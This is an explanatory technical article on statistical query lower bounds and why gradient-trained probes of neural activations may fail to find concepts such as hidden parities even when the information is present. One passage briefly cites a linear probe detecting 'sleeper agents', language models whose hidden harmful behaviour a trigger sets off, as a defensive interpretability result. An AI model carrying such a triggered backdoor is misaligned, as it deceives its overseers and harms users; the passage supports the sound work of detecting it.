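# Statistical query lower bounds on gradient-trained probes of neural activations

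## What does it mean for a concept to be present in activations but hard to read?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing that input. Neuroscientists used this method first, fitting classifiers to recordings of brain activity. Machine learning researchers adopted it in the mid-2010s and use it to find out what a network represents at each stage of its computation.

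Statistical query lower bounds limit what can be learned from averages. A statistical query returns the average of a function over labelled examples, with a small error. Learning theorists have proved that no efficient procedure can find certain functions from such averages alone, even though the functions are easy to write down and compute. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a probe, also works from averages over examples. If the theorems also apply to training probes, a network could hold a concept in a form that a small probe could compute but would almost never learn to compute through training.

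### How researchers train and score a probe

At a given layer, a network turns each input into a vector h of d numbers, its activations. A concept is a property of the input, such as "this word is a noun" or "this statement is true". Somebody has to label every example with the concept's value y, which may take substantial human effort even for one concept (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The encoding is the function that gives the concept's value from the activations, and a probe is trained to approximate that function.

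The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score w·h + b and predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive, so a linear probe that works shows that the concept can be read along a single direction w. The main alternative is a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies h by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero (ReLU), and takes a weighted sum of the results. Both kinds output a probability for each label. Training starts from arbitrary parameters and measures the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, averaged over a batch of examples. Gradient descent then computes how this average would change with each parameter, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

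In a typical study, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech, using word representations from ELMo, an early language model. They trained the probes on 39,832 newspaper sentences with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They halved the step size whenever a pass through the data brought no improvement on separate development data, and stopped after at most 100,000 steps. They then measured accuracy on sentences outside the training set. For concepts with two values, researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

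A low probe score is much harder to interpret than a high one, which shows that the concept is decodable. Decodability is sometimes enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear detector that reached an AUROC above 99% on "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off.

### Why a probe can fail

A probe may do no better than guessing because the activations lack the information, because no setting of the probe's parameters can express the encoding, or because such a setting exists but training never finds it. Statistical query theory addresses the third possibility, which standard accounts of probing tend to leave out. Barez and colleagues explain low accuracy by absent information or a probe that is not expressive enough, although they also warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property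 is not encoded.

The three causes correspond to three parts of the probe's loss. Let V be the family of functions that the probe can express, and let L be the trained probe's average log loss on fresh examples. Then

L = H(y|h) + [H_V(y|h) − H(y|h)] + [L − H_V(y|h)].

H(y|h) is the loss of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, and it is large when the activations lack the information. H_V(y|h) is the lowest loss within the family V, so the difference H_V − H is the extra loss due to the probe's limited form. The remainder, L − H_V, is the extra loss due to training. None of the three terms can be negative. The training term has two possible sources. With too few examples, a probe fits accidents of its training set, which more data can fix. Training can also fail to find the right function even when the examples are more than sufficient to identify it.

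### The XOR of two features

Suppose the activations carry two features, x₁ and x₂, along perpendicular directions. Each feature equals +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The concept is whether the two features agree, so its value is the product y = x₁x₂, which is XOR up to sign.

Plotted against the two features, the four cases are the corners of a square. The corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label +1, and the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the label −1. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and offset b would need all of the following:

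- w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, for the corners labelled +1;
- w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, for the corners labelled −1.

Adding the inequalities in the upper line gives 2b > 0, and adding those in the lower line gives 2b < 0, so no linear probe can satisfy both. There is also a geometric proof. The diagonals of the square cross at its centre, so a line with both positive corners on one side has the centre on that side too. The same holds for the negative corners, so a line separating the two pairs would need to have the centre on both sides, which is impossible.

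A line can still classify three of the four corners correctly, for instance by predicting +1 only at (1, 1), but a linear probe trained on log loss does not converge to such a line. The averages of y, y times x₁ and y times x₂ over the four corners are all zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero when all the parameters are zero. Log loss is convex for a linear probe, so this point is a minimum. The best linear probe under log loss therefore gives every input a probability of one half.

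Two ReLU units remove the difficulty:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1.

When the features agree, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0, and subtracting 1 from their sum gives +1. When the features differ, both units output 0, and the same calculation gives −1. The activations already contained the information, and the linear probe failed because it was linear.

### Parity of k features

A k-way parity is the product of k features that each take the value +1 or −1. XOR is the case k = 2. Flipping any one feature flips the product. If the features are independent and both values are equally likely, then someone who knows k − 1 of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity.

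A small network can compute it for any k. Let s be the sum of the k features. It takes the k + 1 values −k, −k + 2, and so on up to k. Changing one feature from −1 to +1 raises s by 2 and reverses the parity, so the parity, as a function of s, is a zigzag between +1 and −1. Each ReLU unit adds one bend to a piecewise linear function, and k bends are enough:

(−1)ᵏ · [1 − ReLU(s + k) + 2 ReLU(s + k − 2) − 2 ReLU(s + k − 4) + …],

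where the last unit begins to respond at s = k − 2. The weights are small whole numbers and the width is k. Nothing about the parity of ten features strains a probe with a hundred hidden units.

The number of feature sets that could define a parity grows quickly with k, the number of features in the set. Among 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, few enough to check one at a time, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. The data needed to identify the right set grow far more slowly. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so about sixty examples will usually identify the right set of ten. A probe may therefore fail on such a parity even though the activations contain the information, the probe has a suitable form and there is ample data. Learning theorists have proved that algorithms limited to statistical queries cannot do this search efficiently when k is large.

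### Information that processing cannot add

One could test whether a concept is present in activations by measuring the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that a probe estimates this quantity. Subtracting the probe's log loss from the total uncertainty about the concept gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Better probes give tighter bounds, so the paper recommends always using the best-performing probe available, however complex.

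They then show that one can learn almost nothing about the network from this quantity. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to data cannot add information about a concept. The activations are a function of the input, so they hold no more information about the concept than the input does. If no two inputs produce the same activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the input can in principle be reconstructed from the activations, so they hold no less information either. The activations of the language model BERT then hold exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence does. The same is true of every concept that can be computed from the sentence, including those that play no part in the network's processing. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists call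 this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

The same paper's experiments also show how far a trained probe can fall short of the quantity it estimates. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. In theory, BERT vectors contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText vectors, because each word's identity is recoverable from its BERT vector. But the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText in Turkish and 0.06 bits lower in Basque. They attribute the negative differences to the difficulty of approximating the required functions from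 a finite training set. That explanation is plausible, and it means that the errors from the probe's restricted form and its training were together large enough to reverse a comparison on one of the easiest tasks in the field.

### How expressive should a probe be?

If an unrestricted probe can decode anything that the input determines, its accuracy may come from the probe's own computation rather than the network's. Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives every distinct word a random label, such as a part of speech, that the word keeps wherever it occurs. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

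| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the control task, which has random labels. Hewitt and Liang take this as a reason for caution with MLP probes. Pimentel and colleagues disagree. They argue that selectivity merely penalises memory, since a lookup table with no trained parameters is already the best possible solution to the control task, and that memory is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. Its method, which prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier,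 reached 74.48% on random tags, although it was the most selective method in other tests in the same paper.

*Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes a field still divided over whether to use minimal probes or the most expressive ones available. Control tasks also remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that all 50 of its main probes beat a control with shuffled labels, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The most sensible approach comes from Ivanova and colleagues, who choose the probe according to the research goal. An unrestricted probe is suited to testing whether a concept is predictable at all, while a restricted one is suited to testing whether later layers could easily use it. Even then, restricting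 the probe to be linear needs justification, since most layers of a network are not linear.

Both camps worry mainly that a probe will succeed too easily, and their main remedy is to choose which functions it can express. Hewitt and Liang also tried some restrictions on training, such as stopping early or using fewer examples, but again to suppress memorisation. Success on a control task does not show that training could find a parity. A probe can learn random word labels one word at a time, lowering the loss with each word, whereas learning part of a parity does not lower the loss. Spiridonov and colleagues are unusual in treating the optimiser as a possible confounder. They compute their main linear decoder with an exact formula, which is available for linear least squares but not for MLPs in general.

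### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the measure itself. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and define the usable information, or V-information, as the drop in the lowest achievable log loss when the predictor may look at the activations:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|h),

where H_V(y) is the lowest loss within V for a predictor that sees no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, processing can create usable information. An encrypted message determines its plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label, yet a classifier built for ordinary language can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the point that no theorem is broken, since processing only makes existing information easier to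 use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to representations: a highly nonlinear encoding can carry much information in total and little that a linear predictor can use. For the XOR above, the mutual information is one bit and the linear usable information is exactly zero.

This brings the measure much closer to what probing is about, but H_V is the loss of the best member of the family, whether or not any training run would find it. If V contains all ReLU networks of width k, it includes one that computes k-way parity, so the usable information is a full bit for every k. Similarly, a decryption program with the secret key built in is short and fast, so a family broad enough to contain such programs makes the encrypted message fully usable, however hard the key is to find.

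Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information from a finite sample are reliable, but their proof assumes that the best fit to that sample has already been found, and they remark that gradient descent can find it efficiently in practice. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) likewise assumes that training on log loss finds the best member of the family. This assumption may do little harm for many language tasks, but it is false wherever that member is hard to find. In a different setting, *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) illustrates the necessary distinction with two systems that have the same one bit of usable information relative to a common family, although one makes no errors in use and the other is wrong half the time.

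More recently, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, which they call epiplexity, from whatever looks random to that observer. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator counts as random even though a short secret seed determines every bit, because no polynomial-time observer without the seed can tell it from coin tosses. Epiplexity is also defined by a best model, the one that gives the shortest description of the data within a computing limit. But one of the estimates they suggest, the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, depends on an actual training run. A probe whose loss stays at one bit throughout training scores zero on this estimate, whether the labels are coin tosses or a parity that training cannot find.

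## Is training a probe by gradient descent a statistical query algorithm?

Training a probe by gradient descent is close to, but not exactly, a statistical query algorithm. Each update depends on a gradient averaged over a batch of examples, but that average also contains information about the individual examples, and learning theorists have built networks that recover them during training. These networks have little in common with probes, but they show that statistical query lower bounds do not automatically apply to probes.

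### Kearns's model

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to study learning from noisy data. The learner in this model never sees an example. It chooses a function q that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each labelled example (h, y), and it receives an answer v that satisfies

|v − E[q(h, y)]| ≤ τ,

where E is the average over the whole distribution of labelled examples and τ is the tolerance. Each query may depend on the earlier answers. After k queries the learner outputs a predictor.

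If the label y is the XOR of two unknown features among 100, all independent and balanced, the query q = y·xᵢ·xⱼ averages 1 for the right pair and 0 for every other pair. A learner can therefore find the pair with at most 4,950 queries and any tolerance below one half.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) restates the statistical query model, which is strict because the learner must succeed whatever the answers are, as long as each is within the tolerance. If the true average is 0.003 and the tolerance is 0.01, for example, zero is a valid answer, and a learner that receives it cannot tell whether there was any signal. Lower bound proofs rely on such answers.

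The tolerance represents sampling error. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples. A problem that requires an exponentially small tolerance would require exponentially many examples if the learner estimated every answer from data.

### The gradient of a probe's loss

Let f(h) be the score that a probe with parameters θ gives to the activations h, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The log loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y·f(h))). Differentiating its average with respect to one parameter θⱼ gives

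∂L/∂θⱼ = E[ −y · s(−y·f(h)) · ∂f(h)/∂θⱼ ], where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

At a given step the current parameters are fixed, so the expression in brackets is a function of one labelled example. If its absolute value never exceeds B, dividing it by B gives a valid query, and multiplying the answer by B gives the coordinate of the gradient. For a linear probe, ∂f/∂wⱼ is the activation hⱼ. For an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the derivative for the weight from activation j to hidden unit i is that unit's output weight times hⱼ when the unit is active, and zero otherwise.

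A probe with p parameters therefore makes p queries per step, and Tp queries in T steps. An MLP with 100 hidden units on 4,096 activations has 409,801 parameters, so it makes about 41 billion queries over 100,000 steps, the most that Hewitt and Liang allowed their probes. The learner may process the answers in any way, so the argument also covers Adam, momentum and decreasing step sizes, all of which compute the update from past gradients. Each early-stopping check adds one query, for the loss on the development data.

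Actual training replaces each expectation with an average over N examples. For a function with values between −1 and 1, the standard error of this average is at most 1/√N, which is 0.0625 for a batch of 256 and 0.01 for 10,000 examples. All p coordinates must be accurate at once, but this costs little. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ every coordinate lies within

√(2 ln(2p/δ) / N)

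of its true value. For the MLP above and δ = 1%, this is about 6/√N. A gradient from N fresh examples is thus a valid answer to all p queries at a tolerance of a few times 1/√N. This makes gradient descent resemble a statistical query algorithm, but it leaves a gap. The model allows any error up to τ, whereas the error in a real gradient depends on the particular examples in the batch.

### With two label values, only correlations matter

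When y is +1 or −1, every query splits into two parts:

q(h, y) = q₀(h) + y·q₁(h),

with q₀(h) = [q(h, 1) + q(h, −1)]/2 and q₁(h) = [q(h, 1) − q(h, −1)]/2. The average of q₀ is the same whatever the concept is, so a learner who knows the distribution of activations can compute it without asking. All the information about the concept comes from E[y·q₁(h)], a correlational query. Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman established this reduction in 2002.

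The reduction assumes that the distribution of inputs is known. This is a mild assumption for probes, because running the network on unlabelled text produces as many activations as needed, and it is labels that are scarce. A lower bound for a learner that knows the distribution of activations completely also holds for a learner that knows less.

The log loss gradient splits in the same way. Since −y·s(−y·f) equals ½ tanh(f/2) − ½ y,

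∂L/∂θⱼ = ½ E[tanh(f(h)/2) · ∂f(h)/∂θⱼ] − ½ E[y · ∂f(h)/∂θⱼ].

The first term does not involve the label. If the second term is far smaller than the sampling error for every parameter, gradient descent updates the probe almost as it would if the labels were uniformly random. This happens when the label is a parity of many features.

### With more label values, the loss function matters

When a concept has C classes, such as the 45 parts of speech, the cross-entropy gradient depends on the label through C indicators, one per class, that equal 1 when the example belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. Any function of the class is a weighted sum of these indicators, so using only correlations with them loses no information about the class. This is not true of numerical concepts under squared loss, where the gradient contains the factor f(h) − y and the label enters only as y, never as y² or as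 "y is greater than 3".

Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, worked out what this restriction costs. They define a differentiable learning query for a loss ℓ as the average of

∂ℓ(f(x, ω), y)/∂ω at ω = 0,

where f may be any model with a single adjustable parameter ω. The gradient of a model with r parameters amounts to r such queries. Their learner has to find the few relevant coordinates of a function among d independent, identically distributed ones. For this task, queries under squared loss are exactly as powerful as correlational queries, while absolute loss and hinge loss give the full power of statistical queries. Other losses can fall in between, and some do worse than squared loss on particular functions.

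One of their examples is a sum of four products of three:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

The four relevant coordinates are at unknown positions among d, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Finding them takes on the order of d³ queries under squared loss but only on the order of d under absolute loss. The label y has zero correlation with each coordinate and each pair, so a squared-loss learner has to search for triples. At a prediction of 3, the derivative of the absolute loss is −1 when y = 4 and +1 otherwise. Because y equals 4 only when all four relevant coordinates are +1, this derivative has a correlation of −1/8 with each of them, and the learner can find them one at a time.

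Joshi and colleagues checked this on two-layer networks with 100, 300 and 500 inputs, giving the four products random weights. Under absolute loss, the networks learned the function in a number of steps proportional to d. Under squared loss, the time they stayed near their starting error grew faster than d. A researcher who fits a numerical concept with squared loss may therefore miss something that absolute loss would find.

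Training a probe usually involves many passes over the same data. Joshi and colleagues cite a proof that two squared-loss gradient steps on the same batch can achieve more than correlational queries, because the second step behaves like a gradient of a different loss. They expect, but do not prove, that ordinary networks trained in several passes stay within the statistical query class. If they are right, reusing data gives no advantage over correlational queries when the label has two values, because correlational queries are then as powerful as general statistical queries.

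### Networks that recover single examples

A gradient computed on one example can reveal the whole example. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) uses this to prove that if some efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, then gradient descent with one example per step can learn it to almost the same accuracy on a network of polynomial size. The result depends on choosing starting weights that make training emulate the other algorithm. These weights do not depend on which function in the family is the target. The result still holds with some noise in the gradients. It covers parities, which a learner can find efficiently from examples by solving linear equations, but not from statistical queries.

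The same paper proves that gradient descent with large batches and a little added noise does not have this power. The lower bound on its error weakens as the batch shrinks and gives no guarantee when the batch is a single example. So there is a gap between statistical queries and gradient descent, and its size depends on the batch size and the precision of the arithmetic.

Abbe and colleagues made this dependence precise. In their model, a training step clips every coordinate of each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, averages the results over b fresh examples, and rounds the average to a multiple of the precision ρ. They prove two main results.

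If ρ is below 1/(8b), some network trained in this way can match any algorithm that learns from examples. A query with values 0 and 1 has a batch average that is a multiple of 1/b, so an answer with an error below 1/(2b) determines exactly how many examples have the value 1. A learner can use such counts to isolate one example. It counts how many examples in a batch begin with 0 and how many with 1, picks one of the two at random in proportion to the counts, and continues with a longer prefix on a new batch. Once only one example in the batch matches the prefix, further counts reveal the rest of that example bit by bit. Encoding these queries as gradients requires four times the precision, which lowers the threshold from 1/(2b) to 1/(8b).

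If ρ is large compared with 1/√b, rounding hides the difference between the batch average and the true average. Except with probability δ, training with T steps and p parameters then has no more power than Tp statistical queries of tolerance ρ/8. The exact condition is bρ² > C log(Tp/δ), for a constant C that the theorem does not specify. When the number of steps and parameters is polynomial in the number of inputs n, b must be well above log(n)/ρ². The power of gradient descent between the two thresholds remains open.

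The table applies both conditions to the MLP with 409,801 parameters, 100,000 steps and δ = 1%.

| Precision ρ | Some networks can exceed statistical queries if the batch is below | No network can exceed them if the batch is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ | 32 | 1.9 million × C |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 2.1 million | 8 × 10¹⁵ × C |

The two rows correspond loosely to the 8 significant bits of bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and the 24 of standard 32-bit arithmetic. A probe trained in 32-bit arithmetic with a batch of a few hundred is well inside the region where the theory allows training to do more than a statistical query algorithm can. In bfloat16 it is in the open region, unless C is very small.

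The comparison is rough because floating-point error is proportional to the size of the number, whereas ρ is an absolute error. With ρ = 2⁻⁸, the model rounds a gradient of 0.0005 to zero, but bfloat16 stores it with an error of about 10⁻⁶. Hardware also tends to sum 16-bit numbers at higher precision. Both differences make real gradients more precise than the model assumes, so ordinary training is further from the region where the proof applies.

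The condition is much stricter for training on one fixed dataset, because every query uses the same examples and later queries depend on earlier answers. Full-batch gradient descent on m examples has only statistical query power when mρ² > C(Tp log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ)). Even a linear probe with 4,097 parameters, trained for 100 steps at ρ = 2⁻⁸, would need about 150 billion examples times the unknown constant C to meet this condition. Most probes train on small batches drawn repeatedly from a fixed set. Abbe and colleagues expect similar results for this case but do not prove them.

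These thresholds rule out a simple transfer of the lower bounds, but they do not make it likely that an ordinary probe recovers examples from its gradients. The theorem for fine precision proves that some network with some starting weights can do this, and Abbe and colleagues write that their construction "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". A probe starts from random weights, not weights designed to store examples or run an algorithm on them. Abbe and Sandon add that their positive result needs more than one hidden layer, and the usual MLP probe has only one.

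An earlier experiment by Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, points the same way. They generated images on a 13 by 13 grid, coloured each square black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 1,000 images, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent and the standard random initialisation. The network fitted its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. With 169 squares, 1,000 images are more than enough to identify the parity by solving equations, so lack of data does not explain the failure. This is a single small experiment, but its training had no added noise.

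### A limit for ordinary gradient descent without queries

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove limits directly for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They call the formal connection between SGD and statistical queries "tenuous" because the query model assumes adversarial errors, which real gradients do not have. Their argument covers any network that begins with a linear layer and any target that depends on the input through only a few directions.

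The idea is easiest to see with a single hidden unit, whose weights form a vector w. Let hₜ be the example at step t, η the step size, and aₜ the derivative of the loss with respect to w·hₜ. Every update adds a multiple of the current example, so after T steps

w = w₀ − η(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_T h_T).

If the aₜ were constants and the examples were independent standard Gaussian vectors, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. The cosine of the angle between w and any fixed direction u would typically be about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 activations. More steps would make w longer without turning it towards u.

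In real training aₜ depends on the current example and all the previous ones, and learning requires this dependence. Let g be the size of the expected gradient, with aₜ of order one. After T steps the expected gradient has moved w towards u by at most ηTg, while the noise has moved it by about η√T in each direction. The movement towards u exceeds the noise only once T exceeds roughly 1/g². For a hard target, g is tiny while w is nearly perpendicular to u, and this tiny gradient keeps w nearly perpendicular. Training can therefore remain at its starting loss for a very long time, even though the loss surface has no bad local minimum.

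The proof has to rule out rare, enormous updates, since a few of these could turn w towards u by themselves. Barzilai and Shamir measure this risk with a gradient condition number. For one hidden unit, it is essentially the largest possible value of aₜ² divided by its average value. If this number does not grow with d, the true process behaves enough like the random walk for the argument to hold. In the networks that Abbe and Sandon designed to learn parities, some gradients vanish after the network has stored an example, and the condition number becomes infinite. This is reassuring, because the condition number separates these exceptional networks from ordinary ones. It is still not known whether only artificial constructions have large condition numbers.

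The general theorem assumes:

- centred inputs without heavy tails and with a stable overall length;
- independent random starting weights of the usual scale;
- bounded gradients and a sufficiently small step size;
- one fresh example per step.

The authors expect the result to extend to larger batches, with fewer steps but the same number of examples.

One application is to the target sin(u·h), where u is an unknown vector of length √d. Parities on ±1 inputs are a special case of such periodic functions. For Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with common activation functions, Barzilai and Shamir prove that, with high probability and for large enough d, the loss stays within an exponentially small distance of its starting value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds for any width polynomial in d, even if the hidden units compute sines, so that a single unit with the right weights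 would match the target. For d = 4,096 the bound is about nine million steps, though it is unclear from the theorem whether this d is large enough. The paper also gives bounds for smoother targets in terms of the information exponent.

Their applications use the correlation loss, −y·f(h), whereas probes use log loss. In the split of the log loss gradient above, the part that involves the label is exactly half the gradient of the correlation loss. The other part involves only f and the activations. For Gaussian activations, its expected effect on the first layer is a combination of the probe's existing weight vectors, so it adds no information about u. A similar limit for log loss is therefore plausible, but the published applications do not include one.

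### Where statistical query bounds are too pessimistic

Barzilai and Shamir also collect cases in which the query model makes a problem look harder than it is for gradient descent.

The first task is to estimate the mean of a random d × d matrix to a fixed accuracy, measured by the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. Gradient descent can do this by averaging about log d examples, although the query bound implies that the number of examples must grow as a power of d.

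The second task is to find a hidden direction v from noisy copies of the matrix vvᵀ. The bound suggests that this takes about d² examples, but about d are enough. Gradient methods start near a point where the gradient is almost zero, so an adversarial error can cancel it completely, while the noise in real data leaves some of it intact.

The third example is their own and comes closest to probing. The label is one of the d input coordinates, each +1 or −1. About log d examples identify it, and gradient descent on a suitable sparsely connected network finds it in about log d steps. They prove that a learner using vector queries, whose answers may be wrong by a vector of length τ, needs at least τ²d/2 queries. This counterexample depends on treating the whole gradient as one vector with a single bound on its error. If each coordinate is a separate query, as in the derivation above, the average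 of y·hⱼ is 1 for the right coordinate and 0 for the others. The learner then needs only d queries with a tolerance just below one half, and about log d examples are enough to answer them all, so the discrepancy in the number of examples disappears.

These examples are a good reason to distrust exact exponents from statistical query bounds, but they are much weaker evidence against the bounds that matter most for probes. In each case, a statistical query algorithm can still solve the problem with polynomial resources, and the model is wrong only about how many examples are needed. None of the examples shows an ordinary network learning something that would take a statistical query algorithm exponentially long. The only known cases of that here involve specially built networks.

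### What one can claim for an ordinary probe

The question matters little for linear probes. Their log loss is convex, so gradient descent approaches the best linear probe, given suitable step sizes and enough data and steps. If that probe fails, either the activations lack the information or a linear probe cannot extract it.

An MLP probe typically starts from random weights, uses Adam in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, and passes several times over the same examples in small batches. None of the theorems above covers this combination. The reduction of Abbe and colleagues requires far larger batches, and Barzilai and Shamir assume plain gradient descent on fresh examples. There is a proof for gradient descent on the exact expected loss with random noise added to each step, and Abbe and Sandon showed in 2018 that even exponentially small noise makes it fail on parities. A statistical query lower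 bound is therefore a reason to predict that an MLP probe will fail, and proofs for closely related procedures support that prediction, but the bound does not prove it.

The prediction also concerns a family of encodings, whereas a given network has only one. Misiakiewicz (2025), in *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, explains that a single function cannot be hard in this sense because an algorithm that always outputs that function solves the problem without looking at any data. Random starting weights mostly resolve this mismatch. Abbe and Sandon argue that independent and identically distributed weights treat all input coordinates alike. If the distribution of inputs does too, a probe has the same chance of learning any parity of k features, so failure on most of them means failure on each. The argument weakens when some activations differ systematically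 from others, or when the researcher already suspects which features matter and designs the probe around them.

Finally, statistical query hardness predicts when a probe will fail, but statistical query easiness doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. A probe may fail to learn an easy concept because it makes only the queries that its architecture and loss produce. For example, a linear probe misses the XOR hidden among 100 features because it never makes any of the simple queries that would find it. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent can carry out any statistical query algorithm, but again on a network built for the purpose.

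## Why can statistical queries not find a hidden parity?

Statistical queries cannot find a hidden parity because different parities are uncorrelated. A guess that contains nine of the ten right features correlates with the label no better than a guess that contains none of them, so a learner cannot tell when it is close. The lower bound follows because each query can test only a limited number of candidate feature sets, and there are far more candidates than any learner's queries can cover.

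Suppose the activations carry n independent features x₁, …, xₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is y = χ_S(x), the product of the features in an unknown set S. Because the label has only two values, correlational queries are enough. In a correlational query, the learner chooses a function g with values between −1 and 1 and receives E[y·g(x)] with an error of at most τ, the tolerance.

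### Distinct parities are uncorrelated

If two sets of features S and T differ, the product of their parities averages to zero, so E[χ_S·χ_T] = 0. A feature in both sets appears squared in the product, and its square is always 1, so the product is the parity of the features that belong to only one of the sets. For example, x₁x₂ times x₁x₃ equals x₂x₃. At least one feature remains because S and T differ. The features are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which are all zero.

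This step needs independent, balanced features. Liang and Lin (2022), in *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model*, give an extreme case where it fails because the features in the hidden set always equal +1 and the others are random. A learner can then find the set by averaging each feature, without using the labels.

### How many parities one query can test

Let c_S = E[g·χ_S] be the correlation between a query g and the parity of S. For any collection of parities,

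0 ≤ E[(g − Σ c_S·χ_S)²] = E[g²] − Σ c_S².

The left side is the average of a square, so it cannot be negative. On the right, the cross terms between different parities vanish because the parities are uncorrelated. Since g stays between −1 and 1, E[g²] is at most 1, and therefore

Σ c_S² ≤ 1.

By Bessel's inequality, if N parities each correlate with g by more than τ, then Nτ² < 1, so N < 1/τ².

Four features have six 2-way parities. The query g = x₁x₂ has a correlation of 1 with one of them and 0 with the other five. A better query takes the majority value of the three pairs that contain x₁:

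majority(x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₁x₄) = ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ − x₁x₂x₃x₄).

The majority of x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₁x₄ has a correlation of one half with each of these pairs and minus one half with x₁x₂x₃x₄. The squares of these four correlations add up to 1, so the majority must have zero correlation with x₂x₃, x₂x₄ and x₃x₄. At a tolerance just below one half, an answer of zero rules out all three pairs that contain x₁. The majority of the other three pairs also has a correlation of one half with each of them, so a second zero would rule them out too. Two queries can therefore test all six candidates.

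A smaller tolerance lets each query test more candidates, but the data needed for each query grow just as fast, so the total work of the search doesn't fall.

### Counting the queries

Suppose there are M candidate sets and the learner receives the answer zero whenever zero is within the tolerance. Each zero rules out fewer than 1/τ² candidates, so after q queries more than M − q/τ² remain. The learner's final predictor is also a function with values between −1 and 1, so it too correlates by more than τ with fewer than 1/τ² parities. A learner that succeeds on every candidate therefore needs

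q ≥ Mτ² − 1.

As long as every answer is zero, the learner makes the same queries whatever the target is, so it fails on all but at most (q + 1)/τ² of the M candidates, not just one. A randomised learner also succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/(Mτ²) on a randomly chosen target. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) gives a similar bound for randomised algorithms on a broader class of problems.

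One hundred features have 2¹⁰⁰ parities, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a tolerance of 0.001, which takes about a million examples to achieve, each query answered with zero rules out fewer than a million parities, so the learner needs more than 10²⁴ queries. The 41 billion queries of the MLP probe in the previous section would rule out at most about three parities in every hundred trillion. Yet slightly more than a hundred labelled examples usually determine the hidden set of features.

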